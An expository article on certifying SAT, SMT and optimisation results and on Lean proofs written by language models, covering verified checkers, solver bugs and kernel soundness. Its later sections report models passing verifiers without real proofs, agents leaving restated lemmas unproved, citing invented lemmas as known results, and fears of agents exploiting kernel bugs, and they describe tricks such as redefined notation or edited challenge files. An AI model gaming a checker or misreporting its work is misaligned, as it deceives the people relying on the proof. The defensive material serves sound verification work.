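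RAT steps are unsafe in SMT certificates, and Philipp's format excludes them. The step that added a new variable t worked because t could be made true. In an SMT problem, t might stand for x < x, which is always false, so adding t would remove every solution.

Preprocessing is the hardest part to certify. A solver simplifies its input before the search, and each simplification needs a justification. According to Lachnitt and colleagues, modern solvers have hundreds of rewrite rules, and developers change them often. CPC, the proof format of the solver cvc5, has more than 660 proof rules in total. Sundance writes its proofs in eDRAT, an extension of the SAT proof format DRAT that *Extending DRAT to SMT* (2024) introduced. eDRAT proofs take little work to produce but cannot record simplifications, so the format suits Sundance, which does little preprocessing beyond converting the input to clauses.

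### Proving that nothing is better

Proofs of optimality often use *pseudo-Boolean* constraints, in which true counts as 1 and false as 0, and a weighted sum of literals must reach a given number. The payroll clauses become

F + O ≥ 1

A + O ≥ 1

¬O ≥ 1

and the aim is to make F + A + O as small as possible. This form is good at counting. "At most one of 1,000 groups", which took 499,500 clauses in the previous section, is a single constraint here.

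The certificate first records the solution, finance and audit, and the checker confirms by substitution that it is valid and has the value 2. The rest of the certificate must refute any value of 1 or less. The constraint F + A + O ≤ 1 is equivalent to ¬F + ¬A + ¬O ≥ 2, since at least two of the three groups must lack access. The refutation then needs only a few additions:

1. Adding F + O ≥ 1 and A + O ≥ 1 gives F + A + 2O ≥ 2.
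2. Adding ¬O ≥ 1 twice gives F + A ≥ 2, because O + ¬O is always 1.
3. Adding ¬F + ¬A + ¬O ≥ 2 gives ¬O ≥ 2, because F + ¬F and A + ¬A are also 1.

But ¬O is at most 1, so no arrangement with one group exists.

In *cutting-plane* steps, a solver may add constraints, multiply them by positive whole numbers, and divide them, rounding the required total up. Rounding often makes a short proof possible. Suppose another rule requires at least one group in every pair to have access. The constraints F + A ≥ 1, F + O ≥ 1 and A + O ≥ 1 add up to 2F + 2A + 2O ≥ 3. Dividing by 2 gives F + A + O ≥ 1.5, and since the sum is a whole number, it must be at least 2.

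VeriPB is a certificate format built on these cutting-plane steps, and its basic version has only eight types of rule. Szeider justifies using it with a classic example, the proof that n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes with one pigeon each. This proof grows exponentially with n if it only derives new clauses from old ones, but stays reasonably short if it uses cutting planes. The verified program CakePB checks VeriPB certificates outside a proof assistant, and Szeider's PBLean imports them into Lean.

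Importing a proof into Lean can take longer than solving the problem. One problem is to find the largest set of points in a network with no two linked. For a network of 101 points, described by 2,526 constraints, the solver took 29 seconds to rule out any larger set, and Lean took 200 seconds to check the proof of about 63,000 lines. PBLean reaches this speed by running a verified checker as compiled code. When Szeider instead had Lean's kernel check a separate proof for each step, a network of 29 points took 20 seconds, and one of 37 points exceeded the one-minute limit.

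The same approach can show that a plan has the lowest possible cost. In *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025), the verifier receives the planning task, the cost of a plan that another program has validated, and a certificate. The certificate describes a set of situations and contains three proofs, about the starting situation, the goal and the effect of each action, which together show that no plan has a lower cost. The verifier also confirms that the constraints encode the original task, which guards against some of the encoding errors described in the previous section. It runs in time polynomial in the size of its input, but that input includes the certificate, which can be very long.

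### Who checks the certificate

cake_lpr is the best-known verified checker for SAT certificates. Its developers proved it correct in the proof assistant HOL4 and compiled it with CakeML, a verified compiler, so the guarantee extends to the machine code. According to CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking*, the annual SAT competitions use cake_lpr to audit solvers. *count-catcher* (2026) notes in a comparison of checkers that cake_lpr returns a verdict about the file it has read. Another proof cannot build on this verdict as it can on a Lean theorem.

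Szeider ran several checkers on the same certificates. The table gives their computing times:

| Checker | Verified? | Result | 276 MB certificate | 58.7 GB certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lrat_isa | Yes | Verdict | 0.7 s | Not run |
| lrat-check | No | Verdict | 2.8 s | 11 min |
| cake_lpr | Yes, to machine code | Verdict | 8.3 s | 43 min |
| Import into Lean | Yes | Theorem | 13.1 s | 52 min |

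The program lrat_isa read a more compact version of the file, on which the Lean import took 10.8 seconds, about 15 times as long as lrat_isa. Still, the import adds little to the total time for a hard problem. The solver took 294 minutes to produce the 58.7 GB certificate, and 347 minutes when Lean checked it at the same time. An older Lean command, which builds a kernel proof for every step, ran out of memory on a certificate of only 63 MB.

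Verification also doesn't have to make a checker slow. Philipp's verified LRAT checker was as fast as the unverified lrat-trim on one processor thread, and about eight times faster than cake_lpr on proofs of up to 150 MB. These ratios are approximate because Philipp ran the tests on a laptop that was also doing other work. Unlike cake_lpr's guarantee, the checker's guarantee relies on the ordinary Rust compiler.

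Most standalone checkers for SMT proofs are unverified, so users have to trust their code. This includes Carcara, the usual checker for the Alethe format, which is written in Rust. *PICID* (2025), which describes a neural network verifier, argues that Carcara still deserves more trust than most such verifiers because it is mature, much smaller than PICID and uses exact arithmetic. Carcara can also fill in most of the integer steps that veriT leaves unexplained, by having cvc5 prove them in detail.

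The alternative is *replay*, in which a proof assistant reproves each step of the solver's argument. Mohamed and colleagues do this for cvc5 in LEAN-SMT, which supports about 200 of the CPC rules. They compared it with Ethos, an unverified checker for the same format, and with SMTCoq, a verified checker that works with older versions of veriT. The problems came from an SMT solver competition:

| Checker | Proofs supplied by the solver | Accepted | Accepted without holes |
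|---|---|---|---|
| Ethos | 21,541 | 21,196 | 18,018 |
| LEAN-SMT | 21,595 | 15,271 | 14,099 |
| SMTCoq | 4,178 | 4,178 | 4,178 |

Ethos accepted 98% of its proofs, but some of those have holes, which are steps that nobody has justified. Excluding these proofs, the share is 84% for Ethos and 65% for LEAN-SMT. SMTCoq accepted every proof it received, but it received far fewer because veriT solved fewer problems and SMTCoq supports less of the SMT language. LEAN-SMT usually took less than ten times as long as Ethos.

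Replay does much better on goals from proof assistants. On 5,000 problems from Isabelle, cvc5 produced 2,868 proofs and LEAN-SMT accepted all but two, 98% of them in under a second. Lachnitt and colleagues got a similar result when they replayed cvc5's Alethe proofs in Isabelle. In their largest test, which used the same 5,000 goals with up to 1,024 extra facts each, Isabelle accepted 2,906 of 2,924 proofs. The proofs took 1.3 seconds each on average, compared with 0.3 seconds for veriT's. Mohamed and colleagues chose which rules LEAN-SMT would support with common Lean goals in mind, so the competition problems are a better guide to its coverage on other kinds of problems. Lachnitt and colleagues aimed to support all of Alethe, but they evaluated their work only on problems from Isabelle, which differ in structure from typical SMT problems. Alethe also has no rules for bit-vectors yet, so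 it can't be used for many questions about software and hardware.

Lachnitt and colleagues found that Isabelle's Alethe support covered only part of the format, accepted some proofs that broke the published rules, and relied on behavior specific to veriT. They had expected to reuse it almost unchanged because it already worked for veriT. They also had to clarify the format itself. For example, the number 123 could be an integer or a real number depending on the problem's declared logic.

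### What proofs cost the solver

Producing a proof can slow the search, and sometimes a solver has to switch off optimizations that cannot justify their steps. Shah and colleagues measured the effect in 2026 on queries from three program verifiers, Verus, Dafny and F\*. The table gives the percentage that each solver answered within a minute:

| Solver | Verus | Dafny | F\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| z3 without proofs | 99.8 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
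| z3 with proofs | 97.7 | 66.5 | 97.7 |
| cvc5 with proofs | 95.3 | 69.8 | 54.9 |
| Sundance with proofs | 90.2 | 73.7 | 56.7 |

All the queries came from projects that developers had already verified with z3, so z3 was bound to do well. The fairest way to measure the effect of producing proofs is to compare z3 with proofs switched on and off. Switching them on has a negligible effect on F\* and a small one on Verus, but on Dafny z3 loses almost a third of its answers. The table does not show the effect on cvc5, because Shah and colleagues ran it only with proofs switched on.

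Sundance logs its theory lemmas and learned clauses as it runs, which adds very little work. It answered 75% of the Verus queries within one second, compared with 62% for z3 with proofs. Sundance has about 13,600 lines of code, while z3 has more than 500,000. However, Sundance lacks some features, and Shah and colleagues left out the 3% to 9% of queries that needed them. Their proof checker accepted every Sundance proof in the tests except one that ran out of time. When the checker uses other SMT solvers to confirm theory lemmas, those solvers become part of the trusted base.

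Shah and colleagues also point out that program verifiers do not check their solvers' proofs in practice. When Dafny or Verus accepts a program, the user is normally trusting Z3.

### Wrong answers and false proofs

Earlier tests with random inputs found dozens of bugs, mostly in z3, that made SMT solvers give wrong answers. In November 2026, Philipp reported more after comparing solvers with each other, with verified checkers and with exhaustive enumeration.

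One error affects z3's reasoning about finite sets in its default settings. Philipp asked z3 for a set B within {0, 1, 2, 3} that contains 0 and whose union with itself has four members. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets these conditions, but z3 reported that no solution exists. On a similar problem without a solution, it reported that there was one. Every version Philipp tried from 5.1.0 onwards made these mistakes, including one with recent corrections to the same part of z3.

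Two other errors in z3 involve integer division and appear only with the non-default options `sat.smt` or `smt.arith.ignore_int`. Both can make z3 report that a solvable problem has no solution. Philipp reported all three errors on 18 November, and within three days the maintainers had closed the reports, two of them with a fix.

The solver clasp solves *answer-set programs*, which are sets of rules. A solution is a set of facts that the rules support. Researchers have used such programs to look for attacks on security protocols, where "no solution" means "no attack". One of Philipp's examples has a rule that allows a free choice of the facts b and c if b is true or e is false. A second rule requires b. Nothing makes e true, so the choice is allowed and the program has two solutions, {b} and {b, c}. With its default settings, clasp 3.4 wrongly reported that the program had no solutions.

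The mistake comes from a faulty simplification. If a rule offers a choice of two or more facts, and one of them also appears in the condition that the rule counts, clasp drops that fact from the choice. In another example, the same simplification led clasp to declare the cost (1, 2) optimal, although (1, −2) was possible. Such costs are compared one number at a time, so (1, −2) is better because the first numbers are equal and its second is lower. clasp found this solution with a different setting. The error does not affect programs that go through clasp's usual front end, which rewrites these rules. It does affect programs that people write directly in clasp's input format or generate with other tools.

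Another error in clasp occurs only with the non-default option `--sat-prepro=2` and makes clasp print a set of facts that is not a solution. Checking the set against the rules would reveal the error immediately. The maintainers had fixed both clasp errors by 21 November.

No valid certificate exists for a false "no solution" or a false optimum, so a sound checker would have rejected anything the solvers offered as proof. But Philipp also found two LRAT checkers that are not sound. One is lrat-check, the unverified program in the timing table, which comes with the checker drat-trim. It accepts a line that adds the empty clause even if the hints lead to no conflict, or if there are no hints. For the clauses x₁ ∨ x₂ and ¬x₁ ∨ x₂, which are both true when x₂ is, it accepted this as a proof that no solution exists:

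`3 0 0`

If the company removed clause 3 from the payroll specification, a similar line would appear to prove that no single group is enough, although operations alone would be enough. The error can occur without any special option, and Philipp's tests produced 229 cases of it. The developers had corrected it once, but a later change brought it back. Someone had already reported its return and proposed a fix, but the version Philipp tested still had the error.

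The other unsound checker is lrat-trim 0.2.0. Philipp gave it the clauses x₁ ∨ ¬x₁ and ¬x₁, which are both true when x₁ is false. The first clause is always true, so it can never force a value, but lrat-trim accepted a proof that used it to force x₁ and create a conflict. This error doesn't depend on an option either. The maintainer confirmed the error in the released version, and the development version already rejects the proof. Philipp's verified checkers rejected the false certificates that the two unsound checkers had accepted.

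## Proofs written by language models

A certificate from a solver covers one fixed set of formulas. The one-line certificate in the previous section refutes six clauses about finance, audit and operations, and does not apply to a company with four groups. A claim about every possible input needs a general proof. Language models now write such proofs for proof assistants, whose kernels check them.

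### From three groups to any list of groups

The encoder turned "at most one group gets access" into one clause for each pair of groups. With three groups, anyone can go through the eight cases and confirm that the clauses mean this. The general claim is:

*For every list of groups, the pair clauses all hold exactly when at most one group in the list has access.*

Testing lists of three, four and five groups does not show whether the pair clauses are correct for longer lists. Such tests can mislead, as with the colouring constraint described earlier, which was harmless up to n = 12 but removed every solution at n = 13. A SAT solver accepts only clauses, so comparing the pair clauses with "at most one" would require a second encoding of "at most one", which might also be wrong. The proof needs a language that can express both the clauses and the number of groups with access.

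The usual method is *induction*. One proves the claim for the empty list, and then proves that if it holds for a list, it still holds with one more group. An empty list has no pairs and no groups with access, so the claim is true. Adding a group g to a list L for which the claim holds introduces the clause ¬g ∨ ¬h for every group h in L.

- If g has no access, all the new clauses are true and the count stays the same, so the claim still holds.
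- If g has access, the new clauses hold exactly when no group in L has access, which is also exactly when the total is one.

These steps cover lists of every length. An encoder that skipped a pair only on lists of more than 500 groups would pass any test on three groups, but nobody could prove it correct by induction.

In Lean, the statement looks like this:

```
theorem at_most_one (access : List Bool) :
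    access.Pairwise (fun a b => ¬(a ∧ b)) ↔ access.count true ≤ 1 := by
  sorry
```

The list `access` has one true/false value for each group. The left side means that no two entries are both true, and the right side means that at most one is. The proof belongs on the last line. `sorry` is a placeholder that closes any goal, so the file compiles with a warning even though it contains no proof.

A presentation by Lean's developers describes a larger example, in which a general-purpose AI model rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. The theorem covers every sequence of bytes and every compression level, provided the output limit is at least the size of the data.

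Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes that SMT solvers accept only a simple logical language, which makes them predictable enough to run a billion times a day in the security controls of Amazon's storage service. Proof assistants can express far more, but they are notoriously difficult to use, so this generality used to take a lot of effort.

### The generate-and-check loop

The model starts from a file like the one above and has to replace `sorry` with a proof. It proposes one, and Lean compiles the file. If a step fails, Lean returns an error message, and the model edits the proof and tries again.

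Suppose the first attempt to prove `at_most_one` fails in the case where the new group has access. The model could state a lemma that the count is zero exactly when no entry is true, leave its proof as `sorry`, and use the lemma to finish the main proof. Lean then confirms that the theorem follows from the lemma, and proving the lemma is a smaller task of the same kind.

A proof can also call solver-like tools. Lean's `grind` command collects known facts, merges terms that must be equal, tries cases and passes arithmetic to specialised procedures, much as an SMT solver does. It produces an ordinary Lean proof for the kernel to check, so nobody has to trust `grind` itself. The Lean website shows a one-line proof that (x − 1)(1 + x + … + xⁿ⁻¹) = xⁿ − 1 for every n. The proof uses induction on n, and `grind` proves both cases.

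### The May 2026 study of open problems

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) tested the loop on unsolved problems. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, compared a basic agent with a stronger one, both using Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The basic agent runs independent copies of the loop, each of which works in episodes. During an episode, the model makes small edits to the file, and Lean compiles it after each one. At the end of the episode, a program called SafeVerify checks that the theorem is unchanged and looks for forbidden axioms. If the file passes but still contains `sorry`, the model adds a comment about what it has learned and begins another episode. If the file fails, the agent returns to the previous version.

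In the stronger agent, the model can also send open goals to AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system for olympiad-level problems, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. The copies share a pool of unfinished proofs. Lean does not measure how promising an unfinished proof is, so a cheaper model ranks them seven at a time, and the agent favours those with the best ratings.

One of the problems, which had been open since 1996, is Problem 125 in a catalogue of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It concerns the sums of two numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether these sums make up a positive share of the whole numbers, as measured by lower density. In one run, AlphaProof proved everything except the central goal, that this share is zero. The model classified that goal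 as too large and split it into lemmas. One was that some power of 3 is very close, in ratio, to a power of 4, and another was that the sums leave gaps at such places. AlphaProof then proved all the lemmas.

The stronger agent attempted all 353 Erdős problems that had a Lean statement in the Formal Conjectures collection and solved nine, two of them variants of the listed problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gemini had translated these conjectures into Lean, so the agent first had to prove that each formal definition produced the correct first few terms of the sequence. Reviewers then confirmed that the 44 statements were correct and the results were new.

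The Erdős solutions cost a few hundred dollars each, not counting the money spent on the 344 problems the agent did not solve.

When Tsoukalas and colleagues later ran the basic agent on the nine solved problems, it solved them all. The stronger agent was two to five times cheaper on two problems, including 125, but cost about twice as much on the others. The comparison covers only problems that the stronger agent had already solved, so it may understate that agent's advantage. With smaller Gemini models, the basic agent solved none of the nine. AlphaProof alone also solved none.

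In failed attempts, the agent often reduced the theorem to one lemma that restated it in slightly different words, and left that lemma unproved, marked with `sorry`. Instructions not to do this had no effect. In other attempts, the agent relied on lemmas that it had made up but described as known results. A reader could miss an invented citation in an ordinary paper, but in Lean the unproved lemma remains marked.

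### Proof search by late 2026

By August, the best model had settled 147 of the same 492 OEIS conjectures, as Adamczewski (2026) reported in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*. This number includes disproofs, so it isn't directly comparable with the 44 from May.

Proving competition problems had become very cheap by November. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service that fills in the `sorry` placeholders in files that users submit. On PutnamBench, a set of problems from an undergraduate mathematics competition, the service's model use cost $0.17 per problem, including failed attempts. NEAR AI had reported the same cost for its system, at earlier model prices. The other systems that solve at least 99% of the set have reported costs of $3.52 to $74 per problem.

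Difficult open problems still cost far more to solve. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a September test on 68 of them, chosen in advance for their interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 per problem. Only the newest model solved any. Its success rate was 3%, which works out to roughly $10,000 per solution. Additional attempts brought the total to five solved problems.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

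Models can also formalize long proofs that people have already found. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote a complete proof in Lean in eleven days. People wrote the one line of Lean that states the theorem and sometimes suggested what to prioritise.

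Fermat's Last Theorem was the last unformalized theorem on a 20-year-old list of 100 formalization challenges, as Buzzard notes in the Xena Project's *FLT* (2026). Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports a proof with 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and 13 million lines of code. That is more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. For comparison, *LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a system that formalizes research papers, reports proofs of 3,988 to 14,592 lines.

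Anthropic reports that several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that the Columbia University lab DAPLab helped build. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform's contents as a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent could prove one statement by assuming others, which became tasks for other agents. Agents usually reviewed a new statement before anyone tried to prove it, and these reviews exposed several false statements. On the last day, one reviewing agent approved a false lemma, but another found a counterexample before any agent had used the lemma in a proof.

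Prove2Me checks each theorem separately, assuming that the statements below it in the tree are true. Two theorems that relied on each other would both pass without either being proved. Anthropic therefore recompiled the whole tree from source outside the platform. This recheck confirmed that each proof matched its statement and assumed only Lean's standard axioms and the theorems it declared, and that the dependencies contained no loops.

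Buzzard tried to compile the code on his own machine and quickly ran out of memory. He recounts on Xena that he told Anthropic he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and that the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. Ullrich (2026), one of Lean's original developers, counted 60,475 files in the proof, in addition to Mathlib's 8,312.

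Few readers have access to such a machine, and projects are still growing. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, De Moura (2026), who created Lean, mentions a project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of more than a billion. He warns that current methods of rechecking proofs with external kernels do not scale to these sizes. Lean's developers are working on a way to recheck only the parts that have changed.

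In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare parts of the Lean code with the papers it follows. The final theorem requires a, b and c to be positive, which avoids the problem with zero described earlier. Some intermediate results are narrower than the published versions because they cover only the curves this proof needs. As with the lemmas in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, this does not weaken the final theorem.

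Some mathematicians want more than confirmation from Lean that a proof is correct. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results checked in Lean, but he calls this an appeal to authority because he does not know that a theorem is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. His objection is fair if the aim is to understand the mathematics, but the payroll company only needs the theorem about its encoder to be true.

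### Buzzard's four questions

In his November 2026 post, Buzzard gives four questions to ask about a Lean proof, particularly one written by AI. They work well as a procedure:

1. **Does the formal statement match the claim?** Someone has to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, for the reasons given in the section on how a specification can miss the goal.
2. **Does the code compile?** The reader should rebuild it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a program can do, because compiling Lean code can run other programs and even delete files. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* adds that the build must include the file with the main theorem, since a project can compile without errors if that file is left out.
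3. **Which axioms does the proof use?** The command `#print axioms at_most_one` lists every axiom that the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems.
4. **Does a second checker agree?** A separately written kernel is unlikely to have the same bug. Both need to be up to date, because in July 2026 a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, passed Lean's kernel and a week-old version of another checker, as de Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*.

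An *axiom audit* compares the list from question 3 with the three axioms that are standard in Lean. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets Lean treat related objects as equal. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one. A `sorry` in the proof, or in anything it depends on, appears as the axiom `sorryAx`. Proofs that call `bv_decide`, the command for fixed-width integers, depend on an extra axiom for each computation done by compiled code, so an audit that permits only the standard three rejects them. A pipeline that uses this command must accept those axioms or find another proof.

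Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies the four questions to 26 Lean files behind the website's own claims. Six kernels accepted all the files. Under the newest version of Lean, two files no longer compiled, and eight theorems in the others listed `Classical.choice`, which the site's pages had omitted. Thirteen times, a page claimed more than its file proved. The kernels could not have found these errors because they do not check the pages.

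For one theorem with a one-line proof, Lean 4.35.0 lists two axioms and Lean 4.36.0 lists three, although the file is the same. The cause is harmless: the newer version finds a different proof of a fact in its own library. An axiom audit should therefore record the version of Lean.

### Defences against empty proofs

Models rewarded for passing a verifier have sometimes passed it without proving anything. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, and describes a series of increasingly strict checks:

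| Check | What it catches | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Lean compiles the theorem without warnings | Errors and `sorry` in the theorem's own proof | `sorry` in another theorem that it uses |
| Axiom audit | `sorry` anywhere in the chain, and added axioms | Code that stores a theorem without sending it to the kernel |
| Replay of the stored proofs through the kernel | Theorems that bypassed the kernel | Notation with a changed meaning, or damage to the user's system |
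| Comparator | Changed statements and most deliberate tricks | A wrong statement in the trusted file, or a bug shared by every kernel used |

Changed notation is a risk because Lean lets users redefine almost any symbol. A file could display `at_most_one` exactly as above but redefine ↔ so that any two statements count as equivalent. The proof would then be trivial, and the file would still pass the axiom audit.

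*Comparator* prevents this by keeping the statement separate from the proof. The user writes a *challenge* file containing the theorem with `sorry`, and the model submits a *solution* file with the same theorem and a proof. According to its Reservoir page, *Comparator* builds each file in a sandbox and exports its contents. It compares the two theorems, including every definition their statements use, and rejects axioms the user has not permitted. The kernel then rechecks the exported proof, and the user can add other kernels to check it too.

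SafeVerify, which the May study used, also compares a submission with a fixed target, but according to Reservoir, it reads the compiled files. Comparator generally avoids loading compiled files into its own process, because an attacker could craft one that corrupts the program reading it. The benchmark in Reservoir's *Lean Eval* counts a problem as solved only if Comparator accepts the solution.

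These protections require a clean rebuild. If the user compiles the solution outside the sandbox first, the solution's code could alter the challenge file and make Comparator test a different theorem.

Comparator is less reliable when the challenge leaves a definition blank. In some challenges, the model must decide whether a conjecture is true by defining an answer and proving that the conjecture is equivalent to it. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a model could give the conjecture itself as the answer. Comparator would accept this because every statement is equivalent to itself, which makes the proof trivial but valid. Someone has to inspect the answers to these challenges separately.

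The challenge file also needs protection from edits by the model that writes the proof. If the model can edit the file, it can weaken a theorem that it fails to prove, and Comparator will correctly report that the weaker theorem matches. In a pipeline that begins with ordinary language, a model may well have drafted the file too. The company should review the file and lock it before proof search starts.

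## Whether the proof checker itself is sound

Rebuilding a project, auditing its axioms and comparing its theorem with a locked challenge file all rely on the kernel accepting only valid proofs. One exception is enough to undermine all three checks, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Anyone who got a kernel to accept a contradiction could then prove that the payroll encoder is correct, whether or not it is.

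### Two designs for a kernel

In the payroll specification, clause 1 (F ∨ O) and clause 3 (¬O) together imply F. The two main kernel designs handle a step like this differently.

Lean stores the proof as data, called a *proof object* or proof term. If h₁ proves clause 1 and h₃ proves clause 3, the proof object for F is `Or.resolve_right h₁ h₃`, which names a rule and the two proofs it uses. The kernel works out which statement this expression proves and compares it with the theorem. As *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains, the kernel also evaluates expressions, decides whether two expressions are equal by definition, and checks declarations of new types. The rest of Lean only helps to produce proof objects, which users can export and check with a different program. A system meets the *de Bruijn criterion*, named after the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, if a separate, simple program can check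 its stored proofs.

The other design comes from LCF, which Robin Milner and colleagues built in the 1970s. Milner designed the programming language ML for it. In an LCF-style system, "theorem" is a data type, and only the kernel's inference functions can create values of that type. One such function might take the theorems F ∨ O and ¬O and return the theorem F. If it received F ∨ O and ¬A, it would report an error. Other code can call these functions in any order, but the type system prevents that code from creating a theorem any other way.

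An LCF-style system doesn't need to store a theorem's proof once the theorem exists. Paulson (2012), in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle*, quotes the practical reason given in 1979, that "large proofs tended to clog up the working space". Isabelle, which Lawrence Paulson created, has an LCF-style kernel, as do the proof assistants HOL Light and HOL4.

A user who doubts an LCF-style result can rerun the proof, but has to trust the compiler and the running system each time. If the system produces a proof object, the user can instead check it with a program written by someone else. Proof objects can take up a lot of storage, though; an export of Mathlib is 5.9 GB.

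Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, considered whether a proof assistant should withstand deliberate fraud. He imagined a contractor paid to deliver a verified operating system who cuts corners in the verification and hides this by tampering with how the proof assistant displays formulas. Designing against such opponents seemed paranoid to him, but it seems less so now that models trained to pass a verifier write the proofs.

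### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" in Lean that contained no `sorry`. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

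Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. According to de Moura, Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after the report. The official kernel's code for *nested inductive types* lacked a check. These types are defined partly in terms of collections of themselves, such as a company group that contains a list of other groups. The rules for such types were sound, but the kernel did not fully enforce them.

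The older nanoda did have that check. It accepted the file because of an unrelated bug, which its developer had fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report.

A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types was a port of the official code. An additional checker therefore adds much less assurance if its author copied the faulty code.

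Lean's developers immediately began searching for more bugs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped them examine the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity, and they found more programming mistakes. The developers had fixed all of these by 1 August, and nanoda caught every one. De Moura published another postmortem, about the wider search, on 24 August.

In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean at the organization that develops it, gives two reasons for the sudden concern. AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and some people feared that an agent told to prove a theorem might look for a kernel bug instead. Breitner had not yet seen an agent try this unprompted. For now, a payroll pipeline is far more likely to fail because of a missing clause than a kernel bug, but the two failures need different defences.

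### Paulson and de Moura on proof objects

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, used the Collatz episode to argue against storing proofs. He compared proof objects to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere in case of a breakdown, but that also fails to start when needed. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and nanoda had also missed the error in the Collatz episode.

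De Moura draws a different lesson in his own account of the bug, published two days after Paulson's post. He still considers a second checker useful, because the false proof needed a separate bug in each program and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. The bugs found with nanoda in the search that followed also weaken Paulson's claim about the record. But people were looking for those bugs, so none of them is a case where a checker exposed a false theorem that users already believed.

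De Moura also defended the separation that proof objects allow between the kernel and the rest of Lean. Some people had suggested restricting the programming features that let users send unusual definitions straight to the kernel. He objected that everything outside the kernel is untrusted by design, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions itself, wherever they come from.

Paulson's other argument is about kernel size. When a Lean user declares a new type, the kernel generates its induction rule. The proof about lists of groups in the previous section used such a rule. Isabelle's developers instead derive these rules from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel. That work is tedious, but a mistake in it cannot produce a false theorem, because the kernel still checks every inference. Paulson associates large kernels with systems that store proof objects, and mentions that several bugs in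 the proof assistant Rocq also came from complicated features in its kernel.

This seems to be the stronger part of his case, and Lean's developers are acting on a similar view. Arthur Adjedj is leading an overhaul of the kernel's rules and working on simpler kernels. Breitner has also released a tool that builds any inductive type Lean allows from five basic ones: equality, quotients, a one-element type, pairs and natural numbers. The tool proves the rules for each new type as ordinary theorems. Paulson had wondered why systems like Lean could not do this, but apparently they can, at least for inductive types.

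An LCF-style kernel does not guarantee soundness either. Paulson acknowledges that users have found soundness bugs in Isabelle, and recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness. Makarius Wenzel, an Isabelle developer, wrote in 2016 that it was wrong to assume any LCF-style prover is fully correct. According to Kubota, who disputed some of his comments, Wenzel also argued that HOL Light's kernel is provably safe but that OCaml, the language it runs in, does not fully protect it.

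### A bug outside the kernel

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean appeared to accept. The company had found the underlying bug while trying out a code-review method with GPT-5.6. For certain inputs, the compiled version of a text-handling function gave a different result from the function's logical definition. Ilunga (2026) stresses in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* that the kernel's logic was not at fault.

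The bug mattered because Lean lets a proof use the result of compiled code, assuming that the code agrees with the definitions. Proofs that do this depend on an extra axiom. The false proof's axiom list included that axiom, so a strict axiom audit would have rejected the proof.

Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days. But every stable version up to 4.33.1 had the bug. Anyone whose pipeline relies on `bv_decide`, Lean's command for fixed-width integers, therefore has reason to be wary of the compiler axioms it adds.

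### Proving a kernel correct

Separate kernels make a shared bug unlikely but don't rule it out. Breitner therefore wanted a checker proven never to accept a false theorem.

His first attempt was a modified version of nanoda that justified each of its steps as it ran. It interpreted Lean's expressions as sets. When it simplified an expression e to e′, it had to prove that both stood for the same set, and when it decided that e had type t, it had to prove that the set for e was a member of the set for t. By late summer it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use. Much of the time was spent on extra checks needed only for these justifications. For example, before applying a function to an argument, the checker had to confirm again that the argument was in the function's domain.

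This approach resembles translation validation. Breitner gave it up and turned to proving a checker correct once, which adds nothing to the checker's running time.

The result is *con-leche*, which de Moura describes as the first kernel for Lean that is written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem is about *environments*, which are collections of definitions and theorems such as a project together with all the libraries it imports:

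*Every environment that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory.*

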